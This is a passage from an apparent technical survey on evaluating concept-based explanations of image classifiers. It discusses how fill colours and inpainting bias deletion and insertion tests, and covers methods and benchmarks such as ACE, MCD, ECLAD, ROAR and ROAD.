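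Some concepts closely followed objects, such as a dog and its leash, but others did not. In a photograph of a cyclist, the concept that contributed most to "vehicle" covered the rider's body instead of the bicycle. This could be leaked context, but a simpler explanation is that Puścian labeled every patch overlapping the vehicle's bounding box as "vehicle", and a box around a bicycle usually includes much of the rider. According to the slides, sensitivity to noise in the tokens is also an open problem, and SigLIP encodes the scene as a whole more than its fine parts.

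Many vision transformers pose a further problem because they compute the class score from the classification token, not from the patch tokens. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) factorised the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 shortly before its last block. Deleting the concepts from those tokens hardly changed the output (a deletion score of 0.02), because the classification token had already collected the relevant information from the patches. The activations at a tyre's location may therefore represent the tyre well but contain almost no information about its effect on the prediction.

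MCD avoids this problem by using Swin, a transformer that averages its patch tokens before the final linear step, so the patches' contributions still add up to the class score. For transformers with a classification token, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* proposes studying the attention through which that token collects information from the patches.

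## Whether the tests of these methods share the same fault

Much of the evidence that one concept method explains a network better than another comes from deletion and insertion tests. If a method ranks the concepts correctly, accuracy should fall quickly as they are removed and rise quickly as they are revealed. Both tests usually give the network partly blank photographs, so some of the change in accuracy may come from the blank areas instead of the concepts.

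### How blanking can reward the wrong ranking

Suppose two methods explain a classifier of police vans. One ranks tyres above lettering, and the other ranks them the opposite way. The table gives invented accuracies for the classifier after each removal.

| Removed | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Tyres only | 80% | 60% |
| Lettering only | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

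A simple way to score a ranking is to average the accuracy over the three steps, where a lower average is better. With black fill, removing the lettering first gives (90 + 60 + 40)/3 = 63% and removing the tyres first gives 70%, so the method that favours lettering scores better. With grey fill, the averages are 67% and 63%, so the other method scores better, although the network and the two rankings are the same.

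Each fall in accuracy has two parts:

fall = evidence lost + effect of the fill

Suppose that losing the tyres should lower accuracy by 20 points and losing the lettering should lower it by 15. With black fill, the measured fall for the tyres is only 10 points, perhaps because a black disc under a van still looks like a tyre. The fall for the lettering is 30 points, because a black bar across a white door is a conspicuous new shape. With grey fill, the falls are 30 points for the tyres and 20 for the lettering. Grey happens to give the right order here, but someone running the test would see only the measured falls, not how much the fill had changed them.

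The test becomes circular when the method being tested also uses a fill colour. For example, a bird's legs have a long, ragged outline. If the network responds to that outline in the padded segments, the concept's importance score may be too high. Cutting the legs out of a photograph also leaves a long artificial outline, which may lower the network's accuracy and seem to confirm the score. Testing more photographs wouldn't help, because the same error affects both the explanation and the test.

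The size of the removed region also affects the results, so *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* plots accuracy against the share of pixels removed, not the number of concepts. A method can still produce the steepest fall by putting the whole object into one concept, which explains very little. In the paper's test, a PCA-based version of ICE came close to this, with accuracy falling after the first concept was removed and then levelling off.

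### Which fill the published tests used

Ghorbani and colleagues specify a grey value for padding ACE's segments but don't say how they filled the removed regions in their deletion and insertion tests. If they used the same grey, the method and its test would share a fault, and small differences in rank would mean little.

The HU-MCD paper doesn't specify the fill either. In its main comparison, HU-MCD did best in the deletion test and at least as well as MCD in the insertion test, while ACE's insertion results were close to those of a random order. ACE's results are surprising because in its original test, revealing the top five concepts restored most of the network's accuracy. The HU-MCD comparison used a different network and different classes, and it revealed only concepts present in at least 75% of the images. ACE's result evidently depends heavily on the set-up, and the fill may be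 one reason for the difference.

The comparison also has a bias unrelated to artifacts. HU-MCD and MCD rank the concepts separately for each photograph, whereas ACE uses one ranking for the whole class. If a tree hides a van's lettering, the order in which concepts are removed can change for HU-MCD and MCD, but not for ACE.

The missing detail matters most for the experiment in which Grobrügge and colleagues prepared HU-MCD's segments in three ways. Layer masking did better than both versions with grey fill. If the test removed concepts by painting them grey, any shared fault would probably have favoured the grey versions, which would make this result more convincing. If it used layer masking instead, the shared fault would have favoured layer masking. Repeating the test with several fills would show whether the result holds.

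Bianchi and colleagues state that they set the removed pixels to zero. Neither ABC nor CRAFT pads its crops, so this choice gives neither method an obvious advantage, but it could still hide a real difference between them.

### Retraining, imputation and their costs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to make blank regions familiar to the network. Its test, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks the pixels that a saliency method ranks as most important in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the image lacks. Several popular saliency methods did no better than a random ranking.

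ROAR needs new training runs for every method and every amount of removal, and it tests a different network from the one being explained. For example, a factory's network might recognise defective castings only by their pinholes, although the defective castings also came from a different mould. A network retrained without the pinholes could learn to recognise the mould instead and stay just as accurate. Under ROAR, the pinholes would then seem unimportant, even though the original network relied only on them.

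A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the blank regions. If every mask follows the outline of a bird, the outline gives away the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise:

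x = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

Some of a missing pixel's neighbours are usually missing too, so the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The filled region blends into its surroundings, which makes the mask harder to recognise, and the original network needs no retraining.

This works best for small, scattered gaps, but a concept usually covers a large connected region, and averaging turns its middle into a smooth blur. Insertion tests are harder still, because they start with hardly any visible pixels from which to estimate the rest.

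*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* fills in the removed concepts with a classical inpainting algorithm, which continues the surrounding colours and lines into the gap. The paper leaves out the insertion test because the available inpainting isn't good enough for images that are mostly hidden. Grobrügge and colleagues warn that inpainting may also recover the hidden content. If it extends a zebra's stripes across the gap, accuracy will hardly fall, and the stripes will seem unimportant.

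Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made a more general objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A network's output for an unfamiliar input depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Explanations based on such outputs, and tests of those explanations, may therefore reflect these factors rather than what the network learned from its data. They recommend including inputs with missing parts in the original training so that these inputs are no longer out-of-distribution. Their experiments used text classifiers, but the argument also applies to images.

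Training this way avoids ROAR's mismatch because people test the same network they use. But like training with random cutout, it can't help explain an existing network.

### ECLAD: concepts from individual pixels

A different approach is to train the network on images for which the right explanation is known in advance. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) presents such a test along with a new concept discovery method, Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors. Posada-Moreno also led the work on SPACE.

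ECLAD is a form of feature-level cropping that treats every pixel as its own tiny segment:

1. Run the network on whole images and record the feature maps at four layers of different depths.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the image by interpolation and stack them. Each pixel now has one long list of activations, called a local aggregated descriptor.
3. Group the descriptors with a version of k-means that works through the images in small batches. Each cluster is a concept.
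4. To find the concepts in a new image, assign each of its pixels to the nearest cluster.

In a ResNet-18, the four maps have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image gets 960 activations. The descriptors include context, as in other forms of feature-level cropping. When the researchers used only a late layer, the concepts spread into the area around the symbols in the image. Adding earlier layers tightened the borders.

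To score a concept, ECLAD multiplies each pixel's descriptor by the gradient of the class score to get the pixel's sensitivity. It averages the sensitivity over the concept's pixels in images of the class and subtracts the same average for the other images. Suppose the letter B has an average sensitivity of 0.8 in one class and 0.1 elsewhere, while a plus sign has 0.2 in both. Their scores are 0.7 and 0. ECLAD then divides all scores by the largest, so B gets 1 and the plus sign stays at 0. Unlike a TCAV score, this score reflects the strength of the class score's response as well as its direction.

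### Letters with a known answer

The test uses six sets of artificial images, each with two classes of 200 images. A program draws the symbols on a background and saves a mask that shows exactly where each one is.

| Dataset | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|
| AB | A cork-textured A or a green B |
| ABplus | A foil-textured A or a green B, among several other symbols |
| Big-Small | A blue B that is 100 or 40 pixels high |
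| CO | A C or an O with the same texture |
| colorGB | Whether one of the letters is blue |
| isA | A blue A or another blue letter |

Most of the images also contain a plus sign or other symbols that appear equally often in both classes. These symbols don't help a network tell the classes apart, so a good explanation should give them a score near zero.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues call a concept "aligned" if it lies close to a symbol that separates the classes. They measure closeness by adding up the distances from each pixel of the symbol to the nearest pixel of the concept, and from each pixel of the concept to the nearest pixel of the symbol. Representation correctness is the negative average of this total over the aligned concepts, so a perfect match scores 0.

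Importance correctness checks the scores. If I is the importance of a concept,

IC = (average |I| of aligned concepts − average |I| of other concepts) / largest |I|

If two aligned concepts score 1 and 0.6 and two others score 0.2 and 0, the means are 0.8 and 0.1, so IC = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For ACE, the researchers first convert each TCAV score to 2 · TCAV − 1, so that the neutral value of 0.5 becomes 0.

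The comparison of ECLAD with ACE and ConceptSHAP used five CNN architectures, each trained with 20 random seeds. ConceptSHAP learns a small set of directions that preserve the network's accuracy when its activations pass through them. It then scores each direction by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to that accuracy in different combinations with the other directions.

One ResNet-34 trained on the AB images shows what the methods can get wrong:

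- ECLAD found separate concepts for A, B and the plus sign. It scored B as important and the plus sign near zero.
- ACE found B and the plus sign but not A. Several of its concepts were random patches of the same background, and some of these received high scores.
- ConceptSHAP found B twice, but neither A nor the plus sign. It gave low scores to concepts that matched the letters and high scores to others that didn't.

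Across all runs, ECLAD and ACE were about equally good at locating the deciding features, and both were better than ConceptSHAP. ACE did well where features had clear borders, such as the green B or marks on leather. ECLAD had the best importance correctness. The paper's summary says this held in every experiment, but its detailed discussion says only that it held for most combinations of dataset and network.

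The results show that ACE's scores can be badly wrong even when its segments are in the right places, but not that padding causes the errors. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suggest that TCAV itself causes some of them, since a background patch that raises the class score only slightly, but in every image, gets the maximum TCAV score. ConceptSHAP also did poorly, though it doesn't pad segments. Running ACE on the same networks with a different fill, or with padded comparison images, would show how much padding contributes.

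### What the letters leave out

The known answer describes the images, and the network may have learned something else. It can separate A from B by detecting only B and labeling everything else A. A method that correctly gives A no importance would then lose points. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts can lower the score, and they use many networks and random seeds to limit the effect of any one network's quirks.

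The masks also can't represent features defined by something missing. A C differs from an O by the gap on its right side, but the mask for C covers only the letter. If the network uses the gap to recognize a C, a concept located exactly there doesn't overlap the mask it is supposed to match.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose the distance measure over the Jaccard index because activations can drift away from the object or spread around it. That is reasonable for comparing CNNs, but it also means that a concept with some leaked context can still count as aligned if it stays in the right place.

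Big-Small is the dataset most relevant to resizing. ACE enlarges the segments that show a large or a small B until they fill the input, which removes most of the difference in size, the only difference between the classes. The paper's main comparison focuses on AB, CO and leather, so it provides little evidence about this problem.

Finally, the symbols have sharp edges, and the irrelevant ones are balanced between the classes. In photographs, objects blend into one another, and the presence of grass does make a water bird more likely. A method that separates letters from a textured background may not separate a tyre from a wheel arch. Natural images with masks drawn by people would be more realistic, but a mask marks where a tyre is without showing whether the network uses it.

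### Why people can't see an artifact

In most of the user studies, participants look at the example images for a concept and judge whether they belong together, so their answers depend only on the pictures. An artifact, however, is a change in the network's activations. Two networks can produce the same group of forty tyres even if one responds to the rubber and the other partly to the grey border. Participants would give the group the same rating both times, although the importance scores could be very different.

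The study of ABC and CRAFT by Bianchi and colleagues hints that such ratings depend little on the network. Machine-learning experts scored 95.3% on ABC's concepts and 69.4% on CRAFT's, while other participants scored 94.1% and 69.3%. Knowing how a CNN works gave no clear advantage, which makes sense for a task that only requires comparing photographs.

Asking people to describe the concepts doesn't solve the problem. In the HU-MCD study, Grobrügge and colleagues asked participants to name each concept they recognised, then measured the similarity of the words on a scale where 1 means identical. Different people's descriptions of the same concept had an average similarity of 0.49 for HU-MCD, 0.39 for ACE and 0.41 for MCD. For different concepts of the same class, where lower is better, the values were 0.28, 0.29 and 0.38. These figures help us judge whether people can talk about the concepts.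 But if everyone calls a group "wheel", we still don't know whether its vector points towards wheels or towards round things on grey.

Low ratings are just as ambiguous. A network may group images by a texture that people don't notice, and the resulting concept would look incoherent but be accurate.

Studies in which people predict the network's output, such as the CRAFT study, are a better test because the right answer depends on the network. But they can't locate an error, because someone may predict the output correctly from a good set of example images even if the importance scores are slightly wrong.

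### Recent benchmarks

Some benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 avoid blanking, but none of those below fully replaces deletion and insertion tests for image concepts.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) still has this problem. To measure how much a concept matters in a photograph, the benchmark locates every instance of it with an object detector, outlines each one with the Segment Anything Model and fills it with black. The resulting change in a ResNet-18's class probabilities is the ground truth. If the ResNet responds to the black shapes, that response becomes part of the ground truth, and a method that avoids artifacts could lose points for disagreeing with it.

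*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) instead checks whether the concepts and their importance scores can rebuild the network's output. This test needs no blank pixels, but the concepts' contributions can add up to the correct output even if the individual contributions are wrong. Suppose an image has the activations (3, 1) and the class weights are (1, 2), so the logit is 5. With the concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two concepts contribute 3 and 2. If an artifact tilts the second direction to (0.6, 0.8), the contributions become 2.25 and 2.75. The total is still 5, but the second concept now ranks first.

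*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares explanations with human labels, such as those for the parts and colours of birds. Its results raise doubts about whether current methods place concepts in the right part of the image. Such labels avoid the fill problem, but they describe the bird, so if a network relies on the water behind it, an accurate explanation of that network would score badly.

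The most promising design so far comes from research on language models. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as a person's experience. It specifies how the concepts in a text influence one another, changes one, carries the effects through to the others and has a language model write the new version. The difference between the explained model's outputs for the two texts gives a reference value for the concept's effect, and both texts are complete.

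The letter images would allow something similar for concept discovery. The program that draws an AB image has the full background, including the part under each symbol, so it could redraw the image with a B in place of the A, or with the plus sign somewhere else. Both versions would be normal images for the network. The change in the logit would measure the effect of the letter without any hole, fill colour or artificial outline.
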